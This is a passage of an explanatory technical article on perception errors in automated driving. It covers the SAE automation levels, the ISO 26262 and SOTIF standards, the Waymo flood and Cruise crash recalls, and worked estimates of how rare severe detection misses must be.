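# Perception defects in automated driving, with and without a supervising driver

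## How automated cars perceive the road and who answers for mistakes

Perception is the part of an automated car's software that builds a model of the surroundings from sensor data. The car steers, brakes and accelerates according to this model. Perception identifies nearby objects, works out where they are and how they move, and determines which stretch of road is free to drive on. It can miss an object, misidentify it, or detect one that is not there. The harm these errors cause depends largely on whether anyone is watching the road. In a supervised system, a human driver must keep watching and remains responsible while the car steers, brakes and accelerates. An unsupervised system does all the driving, and nobody has to watch.

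Suppose a lorry has broken down in a motorway lane, and a car approaches from behind at 100 km/h with a supervised driving system engaged. The low sun behind the lorry washes out the camera images around it, so the perception software detects no obstacle in the lane and the car holds its speed. The driver sees the lorry, brakes and changes lane. The software's mistake is recorded only in a log file, if at all.

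If the same car meets the same lorry on the same road, in the same sun, but with an empty driver's seat, its perception system makes the same mistake and the car again holds its speed. It hits the lorry unless another sensor detects it or the cameras do so at closer range. There may be a passenger in the back, but the passenger is not responsible for watching the road.

### From sensors to action

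The car's sensors supply images, radar echoes and laser returns. Perception software, much of it trained on examples, merges these data into a world model. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) explains that this model typically contains a list of objects, each representing a road user or some other movable thing. Planning software predicts where the objects will go and chooses a path and a speed. Control software then turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration, and the cycle repeats many times a second. In some newer cars, a single trained network covers most of these steps without producing a separate object list. A lorry that has no effect on the network's output is just as dangerous as one missing from an object list.

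In the example, the chain fails early, because light from the lorry reaches the camera but no lorry appears on the list. The car will then crash even if every later step works perfectly. Molloy and McDermid (2022) explain in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that planning has to treat the world model as the truth because it has no other source to check it against.

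Some mismatch between the car's model of the road and the road itself is unavoidable. The model always lags a little because signals take time to arrive and software takes time to process them, and sensors resolve distant objects less finely than near ones. Trained models often attach a confidence to their output, such as 93% for a pedestrian. But Molloy and McDermid warn that such figures usually lack a sound statistical basis, and that the models are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in their training data, which may well include an overturned trailer. Planning software may therefore be unable to rely on these confidence figures to slow the car whenever perception is unsure.

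### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of light from each direction, so it is the best of the common sensors for telling kinds of object apart and the only one that can read a traffic light. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from an object's apparent size, its movement across successive images, or the small shift in its position between two cameras mounted side by side. That shift shrinks as distance grows, so a one-pixel error in measuring it makes the distance estimate wrong by a hundred times as many metres at 100 m as at 10 m. Cameras also do badly in low light and in scenes that mix very bright and very dark areas. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2026 letter from the US road-safety regulator to Tesla, lists glare, fog and airborne dust as common conditions that reduce visibility. It treats ordinary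 rain and darkness separately, since wipers and headlights can deal with those.

Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to measure distance. It also measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. The shift is 2vf/c, where v is the closing speed, f the radar's frequency and c the speed of light. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, a closing speed of 30 m/s gives a shift of about 15 kHz. Darkness does not affect radar, and fog affects it little. However, most car radars measure direction too poorly to separate neighbouring objects well, and speed does not distinguish a stopped lorry from the bridge above it or the guard rail beside it, because the car approaches all three at the same speed. Software that discards stationary echoes to avoid braking for bridges may therefore discard the lorry too. Interference from other radars, echoes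 that bounce off several surfaces, and wet snow or ice on the sensor's cover also degrade radar.

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. The distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, so a pulse that returns after 400 billionths of a second has hit a surface 60 m away. Thousands of returns form a three-dimensional cloud of points, in daylight or at night, with far finer detail than radar. Most lidars do not measure speed directly, so software has to derive it from successive clouds. Fog, heavy rain, snow, spray and dust scatter the pulses, which shortens the range and produces stray points. Very dark surfaces reflect little light, and mirror-like ones reflect it away from the sensor.

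Manufacturers usually combine these sensors so that one makes up for another's weakness. Tesla, however, moved to a camera-only system in 2021, according to the NHTSA letter.

### Five kinds of error

A miss is a real object or condition, such as the lorry, that perception does not report. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes another miss during a test drive of a hands-free motorway assistant. The car began to change lanes into the path of a fast-approaching vehicle it had not detected, and the reviewer took the wheel.

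In a false alarm, the perception system reports an object that does not exist. A car that brakes hard in response may be hit from behind.

Misclassification means that the perception system detects an object but gets its type wrong. Hoss and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian taken for a cyclist. The label matters because the planning system uses it to predict how the object will move, and cyclists move differently from pedestrians.

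Perception can also detect and classify an object correctly but get its distance or speed wrong. For example, in a country that drives on the right, if the system estimates an oncoming car's speed at 50 km/h when it is actually 80 km/h, a left turn that is safe according to the world model may be dangerous.

The fifth kind is the lost track. A track is the record of one object carried from one cycle to the next, and perception estimates the object's direction and speed largely from that record. When a child walks behind a parked van, her track may end. Once she reappears, perception starts a new track and at first has little data from which to estimate her speed, just when planning needs it.

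These errors can overlap. If radar detects the stopped lorry but the software labels it an overhead sign, the error is formally a misclassification, but the car behaves as if it had missed the lorry. Any of the five can also occur when no part is broken. Engineers apply ISO 26262 to faults in electronics and software. For the limits of a design that works as built, they use ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

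### What the SAE levels divide up

The usual vocabulary for dividing work between driver and car comes from J3016, a document of the engineering association SAE International. ISO publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021). J3016 starts from the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does in real time, such as steering, controlling speed, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Part of that task is object and event detection and response. Perception handles the detection, which means noticing, recognising and classifying whatever matters on the road, and the rest is preparing a response and carrying it out.

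The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, including roads, speeds, weather and time of day. An ODD can be narrow. The American version of Mercedes's Drive Pilot worked only on approved motorways, in suitable weather and daylight, at up to 40 mph, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*; Mercedes left the system out of this year's updated S-Class. Fallback is what has to happen when the car leaves its ODD or a failure stops the system from driving reliably. Either a person takes over driving, or a person or the system brings the car to a stable, stopped state, called a minimal risk condition.

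The levels follow from who does which part. The table applies these roles to a perception error.

| Level | What the system does | Who must notice the error | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Warns or intervenes briefly at most | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
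| 3, conditional automation | Whole driving task within its ODD | System | System; the user after a takeover request |
| 4, high automation | Driving task and fallback within its ODD | System | System |
| 5, full automation | Driving task and fallback wherever a driver could manage | System | System |

A level applies to the feature engaged at a given moment, so the same car can run at Level 2 on one road and at Level 0 on the next. The level describes the role that the design assigns to a person, regardless of what that person does, so someone who stares at a phone while a Level 2 system steers is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking also depends on perception, but it falls outside Levels 1 to 5 because it acts only for a moment.

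A Level 2 system needs to detect only what it uses for steering and speed control, such as lane markings and the vehicle ahead, and the driver handles the rest. A car that drives on towards a stationary lorry can therefore still meet the Level 2 definition. J3016 does not count a passing lapse of this sort as a system failure if it comes from an inherent limit of the design. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the best-known current example of a Level 2 system. It can follow a route through city streets, but in November 2026 it still required driver supervision, according to InsideEVs' *Mercedes' Answer To Tesla FSD Requires Hands On The Wheel*. The design relies on the driver to catch what the system misses, and how reliably drivers do so has to be tested by experiment.

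### From Level 2 to Level 3: nobody has to watch

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road. SAE International's *J3016* calls this person a fallback-ready user, who must respond to a request to take over and to any vehicle failure that is easy to feel. In examples from the previous edition (2018), the user should take over even without a request if a broken tie rod in the steering makes the car lurch to one side, but does not have to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror.

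A missed lorry, like the mirror glass, is an example of what engineers call a silent failure, in which the system does not detect its error and so gives no warning. The car keeps running smoothly, and a person who is reading has no sign that the lane ahead is blocked. In the table, the system is responsible for noticing the error, but it is also what made the error. Unless it has an independent way to find the error, nobody will catch it before the car reaches the lorry.

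A takeover request helps when the system recognises a problem early enough. In one of J3016's examples, a radar fails, and the car asks the user to take over, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds. Late detection doesn't leave that much time. If a Level 3 car travelling at 80 km/h first detects a stationary lorry at 60 m, it will cover that distance in 2.7 seconds, which is hardly enough for a user who is reading to look up, understand the scene and brake. The car itself can stop in about 41 m by braking at 6 m/s², and it must do so because avoiding collisions is part of the system's task from Level 3 upwards.

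BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S is a current Level 3 car. China approved it in December 2025, and a pilot fleet has driven on designated Beijing routes since January 2026, as Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported in late October. Its operational design domain covers three routes at up to 80 km/h, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*.

### From Level 3 to Level 4: nobody has to take over

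A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help whenever it cannot continue driving, either by stopping in its lane or by pulling off the road. It may ask a person to take over, but it cannot depend on a response. Some Level 3 cars can also pull over when there is a clear shoulder, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot always do this throughout their operational design domain (ODD). If the user of a Level 3 car never responds to a takeover request, a separate vehicle function may bring the car to a controlled stop on its current path.

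Going from Level 2 to Level 3 removes the supervising driver, who might have noticed an object that the system missed without warning. Going from Level 3 to Level 4 removes the person who could take over when the system reports a problem, such as fog too thick for its sensors, so a Level 4 car in that fog must still perceive enough to stop safely. A lorry that no sensor registers is equally dangerous at Levels 3 and 4. Level 5 keeps the same roles as Level 4 but removes the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), so the system must cope wherever a human driver could.

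Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4. In mid-November 2026 they were still carrying passengers on city streets with nobody at the wheel, according to Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. The company had suspended driverless rides on freeways, but ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported that it was continuing tests there with trained specialists behind the wheel. These specialists can catch what the car's perception system misses.

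J3016 states that its levels are not a ranking of quality, though the numbering makes them look like one. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews complaints that the middle levels confuse buyers, and points out that a person sitting in a hands-free Level 2 car may struggle to tell it from a Level 3 one. That confusion is dangerous because only the Level 2 car still needs a driver watching the road. Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, distinguishes the two by responsibility, which lies with the driver at Level 2 and with the machine at Level 3. This describes the design correctly, but SAE International calls its levels technical rather than legal, so the law of the place where a crash happens determines who pays or stands trial.

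## What counts as a perception defect

When a car drives into a broken-down lorry that it failed to detect, "perception defect" can refer to four different things. If a part broke, such as the camera's image sensor, engineers call that a fault. If every part worked but the design was too weak for the situation, for example because the detection software cannot find a lorry in front of a low sun, they call it a functional insufficiency. In either case the software then produced a wrong output, an object list without the lorry, which is a perception error. The car then held its speed, which is hazardous behaviour.

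The distinction determines what needs repair, since a new camera will not fix software that cannot cope with glare. Faults and insufficiencies stay in the car after the drive and can cause the same crash again, so they are defects in the everyday sense. A perception error is an event that may last for only a single camera image, and even a well-built system produces some.

### Broken parts and weak designs

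ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's safety-related electrical and electronic systems. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard's vocabulary to cameras, lidar and radar. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component or system fail. It may cause an error, which is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. The error may in turn lead to a failure, in which the component stops doing its job. For example, a lidar has a fault when its laser diode loses some of its power. If the weaker pulses return no echo from a dark lorry, the measured scene is wrong, which is an error. The failure is that the lidar no longer detects such lorries at the range it should.

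ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction. Under the standard, a functional insufficiency can lie in the specification of what the whole vehicle should do, or in the specification or performance of its electrical and electronic elements. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give as examples a specified braking level that is too low for some situation, a detection range that is too short for the roads on which the car will drive, and a detector that misses too many obstacles. ISO listed the standard for revision in October 2025.

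The division between the two standards is harder to apply to trained software. If a detector misses trailers because its training data contained too few of them, one could call the gap in the data a fault that the developers introduced. ISO 21448 treats such insufficiencies separately from faults, on the grounds that they need different countermeasures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this separation forces engineers to keep two sets of analyses consistent and leaves problems such as sensor noise without a clear validation method under ISO 26262.

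A good result under one standard therefore does not carry over to the other. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a perception module rated QM under ISO 26262, meaning that ordinary quality management is enough. The module can still create a hazard without any hardware failure if it fails to recognise objects in certain conditions. Many perception researchers, including Possenti and colleagues, use the word "fault" broadly enough to include fog and rain, which are not faults in the sense of ISO 26262.

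### From triggering condition to harm

A functional insufficiency can lie dormant for years until a triggering condition activates it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe the chain of causes that underlies ISO 21448, which looks like this for the lorry:

| Link in the chain | In the lorry example |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A stationary lorry with low sun behind it |
| Functional insufficiency | The camera and detector cannot pick out a lorry in a washed-out image |
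| Perception error | The object list contains no lorry |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake |
| Hazardous event | The car does not brake while the lorry blocks its lane |
| Harm | The collision injures people |

The triggering condition includes the missed object as well as the light or weather around it, because the same detector might find a darker lorry in the same sun. Other circumstances matter only after the detector has missed the object. A wet road has little effect on whether the camera detects the lorry, but it lengthens the braking distance. Failing to brake on an empty road harms nobody, so the table separates hazardous behaviour from a hazardous event.

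A driver can prevent a hazardous event from causing harm. For example, if a perception error keeps a supervised system from braking for a broken-down lorry, the driver can see the lorry and brake. The perception error and the hazardous behaviour have still occurred, but there is no crash to investigate. At Level 3 the user can prevent the harm only with enough warning, and at Level 4 nobody in the car has that task. Other road users may still avert the harm, for instance by accelerating or changing lane, but a broken-down lorry cannot move out of the way.

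The driver's check can also fail. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as reading a phone while a Level 2 system steers, partly because misuse makes a hazard harder to control. The triggering condition in this example, a low sun that washes out the camera image, may also dazzle the driver.

Whether an error leads to hazardous behaviour depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the detector could first pick up the lorry at 150 m and processes ten images a second, and the car brakes at 6 m/s². From 100 km/h the car needs about 64 m to stop, which leaves 86 m to spare. The car travels 2.8 m between images, so ten misses in a row are harmless, but after about three seconds of continuous misses it can no longer stop in time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore analyse sequences of errors and define a hazardous error pattern by how long the errors last and how large they are.

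### Misperceptions and misperception patterns

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines perception errors mathematically. A perception task is a function T that maps each input in a set X, such as a camera image, to the correct output in a set Y, such as a list of boxes around vehicles. A real component is another function C from X to Y that developers build to approximate T. A misperception is an input-output pair (x, y) in which y ≠ T(x), so the component produces one whenever C(x) ≠ T(x).

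Taken literally, this definition treats a box that is one pixel too wide the same as a missing pedestrian. Salay and colleagues use misperception patterns to single out the errors that matter. For a single image, a pattern maps each correct output to the set of wrong outputs of interest. Their example is FN₂₀ (FN stands for false negative), which covers every output that misses an object within 20 m of the car. If a pedestrian stands 12 m away and a lorry 60 m away, an output that misses the pedestrian belongs to FN₂₀, but one that misses only the lorry does not, although it is still a misperception. If there is no object within 20 m, the set is empty.

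Patterns can also describe whole stretches of driving. Salay and colleagues use 30FN₂₀ for stretches in which at least 30% of the moments contain such a miss. In a five-second stretch at ten images a second, that is at least 15 images. The percentage doesn't show how the misses are distributed. Fifteen in a row blind the car for a second and a half, whereas 15 scattered ones may do little damage if tracking bridges the gaps.

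Whether a pattern is hazardous depends on the situation, so Salay and colleagues pair each hazardous pattern with a driving scenario. In one example, the car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The matching pattern contains the sequences of missed detections, or of wrong positions and speeds, that would make the car turn too close in front of an oncoming vehicle. The same errors would matter much less if the car were parked.

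### What "true" means when labels are disputed

The definition assumes that someone has decided T(x) for every image. In tests, people often set the correct output by labelling recorded images according to written rules, and they can disagree. One labeller might mark a dozen pixels behind a hedge as a pedestrian while another leaves them out. A person pushing a bicycle could count as a pedestrian, a cyclist, or a pedestrian and a separate bicycle.

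In the hedge example, whether somebody is standing there is a question of fact that a lidar measurement or a later image may settle. The bicycle example is a matter of convention, so no measurement will help. ISO 26262 allows for this by defining error relative to the "true, specified or theoretically correct value". The specification has to supply that value when there is no fact to discover.

A sensible specification starts from what the car has to do. The label for the person pushing the bicycle matters to safety only if it changes the gap the planning software leaves or the movements it predicts. If the software would predict that a cyclist will ride off at 20 km/h, the rule should reflect how people who push bicycles move. A bad rule is an insufficiency of specification, and it is dangerous because tests will not reveal it. The detector matches every label and scores no misperceptions,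 but still gives the planning software wrong information about the road.

### A dirty lens, low sun and an unknown object

Possenti and colleagues assign interference from outside the sensor to ISO 21448, and defects in hardware, calibration and software to ISO 26262. By that division, mud on an undamaged camera lens is a triggering condition, and the insufficiency is that the system can neither see past the mud nor detect it. If the mud stays on because the washer pump has failed, there is also a fault. If grit has scratched the lens, the scratch is a fault even after cleaning. All three cases may produce much the same blurred image, so engineers cannot always tell from the recording which standard applies. Possenti and colleagues have a separate category for problems that act together, as the mud and the failed pump do.

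Low sun is easy to classify under the standards. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) lists the blinding of cameras by direct sunlight as a typical SOTIF limitation. Such blinding is harder to fit into the formal definition of a misperception, because T takes the image as its input and gives only one output for each image. A completely white image could come from an empty road or from a road with a lorry on it, and T cannot give the correct output for both. If the correct output for a white image is an empty list, the detector has made no error even when the car hits the lorry. Engineers can avoid this problem by comparing the output with the actual scene instead of the image, which makes the miss an error of the camera and the detector together. They can also add "unable to see" to the possible outputs and count an empty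 list as wrong whenever the image is white.

When an object's class is absent from the training data, whether missing the object counts as a misperception depends on the specification. Suppose an overturned trailer lies across the road, and the detector has learned only cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. No component has failed, and the trailer's unusual appearance is part of the triggering condition. If the developers specified that the detector should report every obstacle, missing the trailer is a misperception and points to a performance insufficiency. If they specified only the four classes and labelled their test images accordingly, an empty object list matches the specified truth, so there is no misperception by that standard and the insufficiency lies in the specification.

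### Waymo's flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected potentially impassable water, slowed down and drove on. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that the recall followed severe weather in San Antonio, where a Waymo car entered a flooded, impassable road. The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

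Perception worked at least in part, because the car detected the water and slowed down. The failure was in the response, as the car should have stopped. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so the reason for that response is unknown. The driving policy may have prescribed slowing down for any water that might be impassable. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) treats a remotely driven vehicle's fallback strategy as inadequately specified if it cannot deal safely with foreseeable situations. By the same reasoning, such a driving policy would have an insufficiency of specification, because flooded roads after heavy rain are foreseeable.

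Perception may also have contributed. Whether a car can get through depends on the water's depth and current and the state of the road underneath, none of which a camera can measure directly. "Potentially impassable" could describe a shallow sheet of water or a metre-deep torrent. If the software underestimated the depth, a better estimate might have led the same policy to stop the car. Stopping for every puddle would also be risky, because a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind.

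Waymo's interim remedy is the same whether or not the failure counts as a perception defect. The company tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. These changes narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how the cars respond to floodwater. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), listed the final remedy as still under development. In a supervised car, an attentive driver could have stopped before reaching the water.

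### Cruise's misread collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian who was crossing against the signal had stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later the Cruise car moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 6 m.

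Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the crash and filed a redacted version of the findings with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. On the morning of the crash, the car's software had flagged the right front camera for recalibration. The work order records sensor cleaning and calibration tests, which confirmed the problem was resolved. The system was not in a degraded state immediately before the crash.

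A series of errors caused the trouble. After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car tracked her only intermittently. It braked a quarter of a second before the impact because it detected occupied space ahead, which it can do without recognising the object. At that moment, the lidars that feed the collision detection software had only her raised leg in view. The software uses the latest object track to work out where a collision occurred, and this track placed her beside the car. It therefore reported a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map kept the software from registering this.

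According to Exponent, the intermittent classification did not affect what the car did after the collision, because the collision software treated everything other than motor vehicles and similarly large objects as a vulnerable person. The harmful error was about where the car had been struck. In the terms of Salay and colleagues, the task was to determine that location, the correct output was "front", and the component's output was "side". This was a perception error, even though it concerned an event and not an entry in the object list. The map error was different because it was already in the stored data before the car reached the junction. It comes close to a fault in the broad sense of an abnormal condition, although Exponent reported no software fault.

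Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect by its result, which was that the car could try to pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was. The recall covered 950 systems, and Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Unlike the car in Waymo's recall, which detected the danger but responded too weakly, Cruise's car misclassified the collision and then responded as programmed.

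The programmed response was itself questionable. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that map errors are inevitable and that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. On this view, the crash also exposed an insufficiency of specification, because the design let the car continue to a minimal risk condition without that check. Koopman adds that a safety supervisor in the car could have prevented the dragging. Exponent likewise concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. However, the car moved off faster than anyone can react, so a supervisor whose foot was not already on the brake would have shortened the dragging, not prevented it. The dragging lasted about seven seconds, so even a late stop could have spared the pedestrian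 much of it.

### Systems without an object list

Exponent could trace the crash this closely because Cruise's software had separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. Investigators replayed each stage's output image by image and saw where it went wrong. This may not be possible with an end-to-end learned system, in which one network turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands, because the network's intermediate values have no agreed meaning to check against what was on the road.

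This undermines the definition of a misperception, because if the outputs in Y are paths, T(x) would have to be the one true path for the image x, and no such path exists. A car behind a stationary lorry can wait or change lane, and can brake early or somewhat later. As Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out, neither prediction nor planning has a ground truth. Engineers can judge how good a plan is or how far it departs from a desired policy, but they cannot tell from a departure whether the network failed to detect the lorry or detected it and responded badly.

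Engineers can partly recover the distinction by running the network on a recorded scene, then running it again with the lorry removed from the images. If the planned path stays the same, the lorry had no influence on it, which amounts to a miss. If the car slows for the lorry but does not stop, the network used information about the lorry but responded too weakly, much as happened on Waymo's flooded road. The test is limited because the network may have reacted to the lorry's shadow, or to traces that the editing left in the image.

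Developers can also train an end-to-end network to produce object boxes alongside its path, and compare the boxes with labels. But the path does not have to depend on the boxes. The network may draw a box around a lorry and still plan a path through it, or brake for a lorry without drawing a box around it.

The other links of the SOTIF chain still apply. A stationary lorry in front of a low sun is still a triggering condition, a network that does not brake for it has a functional insufficiency, and holding speed is still hazardous behaviour. But engineers can no longer compare an object list with the road and assign the mistake to perception. Calling the problem a perception defect is now a causal claim that the car would have braked if the lorry had influenced the output as it should. Engineers can support that claim with experiments, but they cannot settle it from a single log entry. Retraining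 the network can also change both how it perceives and how it plans, so engineers have to test both again.

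## Which perception errors can cause a crash and how rare they must be

Perception software makes errors all the time, and most of them have no effect on how the car drives. If a detector loses a parked car across the street for half a second, the planning software will usually keep the same path and speed. Only a small share of errors can lead to a crash, but a detector that is very accurate on average may still make too many of those errors.

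### Why accuracy is a poor measure of safety

Researchers usually rate detectors by average precision. Precision is the share of reported objects that exist, and recall is the share of existing objects that the detector reports. Reporting lower-confidence detections raises recall but lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number, and mean average precision (mAP) averages that number over classes such as cars and pedestrians.

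Every object of a class counts equally in this score. Missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a vehicle 10 m ahead on a collision course (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*). The direction of a position error doesn't affect the score either. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lorry ahead that one detector places too near and another too far away. Both detectors get the same score, but only the second error leaves the car with less room to brake than the planning software has calculated.

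Average precision also does not show whether misses are scattered or consecutive. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) adds that a large error may not matter if the car still responds correctly, for instance by braking for a cyclist it has mistaken for a pedestrian.

To estimate how many perception errors matter, Kaul and colleagues ran three detection and tracking systems on two public collections of recorded driving, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. They calculated how hard the car would have had to brake or steer because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The true share of harmless errors is probably higher, because their method ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars in nuScenes that the method rated critical for braking were outside the path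 of the car carrying the sensors.

### Errors that change the car's decision

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, call a perception error safety-relevant if and only if it changes the planning software's safety decision. The car then either makes an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or fails to make a necessary one.

Perception errors can be sorted into two types. Type I errors make the situation look more dangerous than it is, such as when the perception system detects an object that does not exist or places a real one too near. Type II errors make the situation look less dangerous, such as when the system misses an object, places the vehicle ahead too far away, or overestimates that vehicle's speed.

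When one car follows another, three distances decide whether a Type II error is safety-relevant. They are the real distance to the vehicle ahead, the distance that perception reports, and the minimum safe distance. Oboril and colleagues take the last from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe driving based on speeds, reaction times and braking. The error is safety-relevant if

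real distance < safe distance < perceived distance.

Suppose the safe distance is 80 m and perception places a lorry 10 m too far away. If the lorry is 60 m ahead, the error is harmless because the perceived distance of 70 m still makes the car brake. If the lorry is 75 m ahead, the error is safety-relevant because the perceived distance is 85 m and the car does not brake. A missed vehicle counts as infinitely far away, so missing any vehicle closer than the safe distance is safety-relevant.

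ISO 26262 grades the severity of injuries from S0 (none) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal). Oboril and colleagues call a safety-relevant error severe if it can cause a collision graded S2 or S3. For motorways, they assume a collision reaches these grades when the two vehicles' speeds differ by more than 30 km/h at impact. They describe this as a rough estimate that ignores secondary collisions.

Even a severe perception error causes harm only in some traffic situations. A situation is termed potentially dangerous if a perception error will cause a collision in it. A Type II error could cause a collision when the automated car is approaching a stationary vehicle, but missing a vehicle that is pulling away has no consequences. A Type I error could cause a collision when another car is following so closely that its driver cannot react to sudden braking.

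### From error rate to crash rate

A crash caused by perception requires an error and a dangerous situation at the same time. If the two are independent, the crash rate for each type of error is the error rate multiplied by the probability of being in a situation where that type causes a crash. Adding the two types gives

λ = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂,

where λ is the number of crashes per hour, λ₁ and λ₂ are the hourly rates of Type I and Type II errors, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the matching dangerous situations. The inverse, 1/λ, is the mean time between failures (MTBF), which here means the average time between crashes.

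For example, if a system makes two severe misses in 1,000 hours and spends a tenth of its time in situations where a miss causes a crash, it will crash 0.2 times in 1,000 hours on average, or once in 5,000 hours. In a supervised system, the crash rate is this result times the probability that the driver fails to step in. Independent sensors that detect what the others miss lower the system's error rates.

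Both the error rate and the probability of a dangerous situation vary with speed and road type. Oboril and colleagues therefore multiply the two separately for each speed range and weight each result by the share of driving time spent in that range.

### German motorways as a worked example

Oboril and colleagues applied the model to a car staying in its lane on a motorway at 80 to 180 km/h. They took traffic data from highD, a dataset of 150 hours of German motorway traffic filmed by drones. They considered only misses, because a false alarm would do serious harm in this traffic only if it caused hard braking for more than a second.

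A situation counted as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking or the following car was less than five seconds from hitting it. The table shows how the probabilities combine.

| Speed range | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
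| All speeds | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

About a fifth of severe misses would therefore lead to a crash. Oboril and colleagues put the share of severe errors that cause crashes at 19.9%, which matches the table. At one point they give the sum as 0.176, but that is the probability for the middle speed range alone.

An average of 10⁶ hours between severe crashes allows 10⁻⁶ such crashes per hour. Dividing this rate by 0.199 gives about 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour, or one every 200,000 hours. A system that processes ten images a second would process about 7 billion in that time. This calculation assumes the miss rate is the same at all speeds, which Oboril and colleagues consider reasonable as long as the sensors' range exceeds the safe distance.

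The target of 10⁶ hours is about eight times better than human drivers achieve. Oboril and colleagues use a count of 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries on German motorways in 2019, over 252.8 billion kilometres driven. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one accident in about 1.3 × 10⁵ hours. A system that matched this record could make about 4 × 10⁻⁵ severe misses an hour, or one in 25,000 hours.

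### A lidar detector tested in 2022

Oboril and colleagues also used the model to estimate a crash rate from measured errors. They tested PointPillars, an academic lidar detector, on 1.4 hours of recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. The detector made three severe misses, which lasted a total of 17 frames, or complete lidar scans. Counting each frame as a separate error gives 17/1.4, or 12.1 errors per hour, which the paper mistakenly labels "per second". Multiplying this rate by 0.199 gives a severe crash about every 25 minutes.

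The permitted rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour is more than two million times lower. However, the test is a poor guide to how cars on the road perform, because PointPillars found only around 90% of objects and used a single sensor, whereas production systems combine several. Three events are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if misses occurred at random, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4 to 6.3 events per hour.

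The calculation also combines data from Lyft and highD that do not match well. Lyft's recordings contain no detailed object speeds, so the researchers assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary and that the car was driving at the speed limit. They then multiplied the result by probabilities from highD, where most vehicles ahead are moving. This overstates the crash rate the same detector would have in real motorway traffic.

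### When errors and danger coincide

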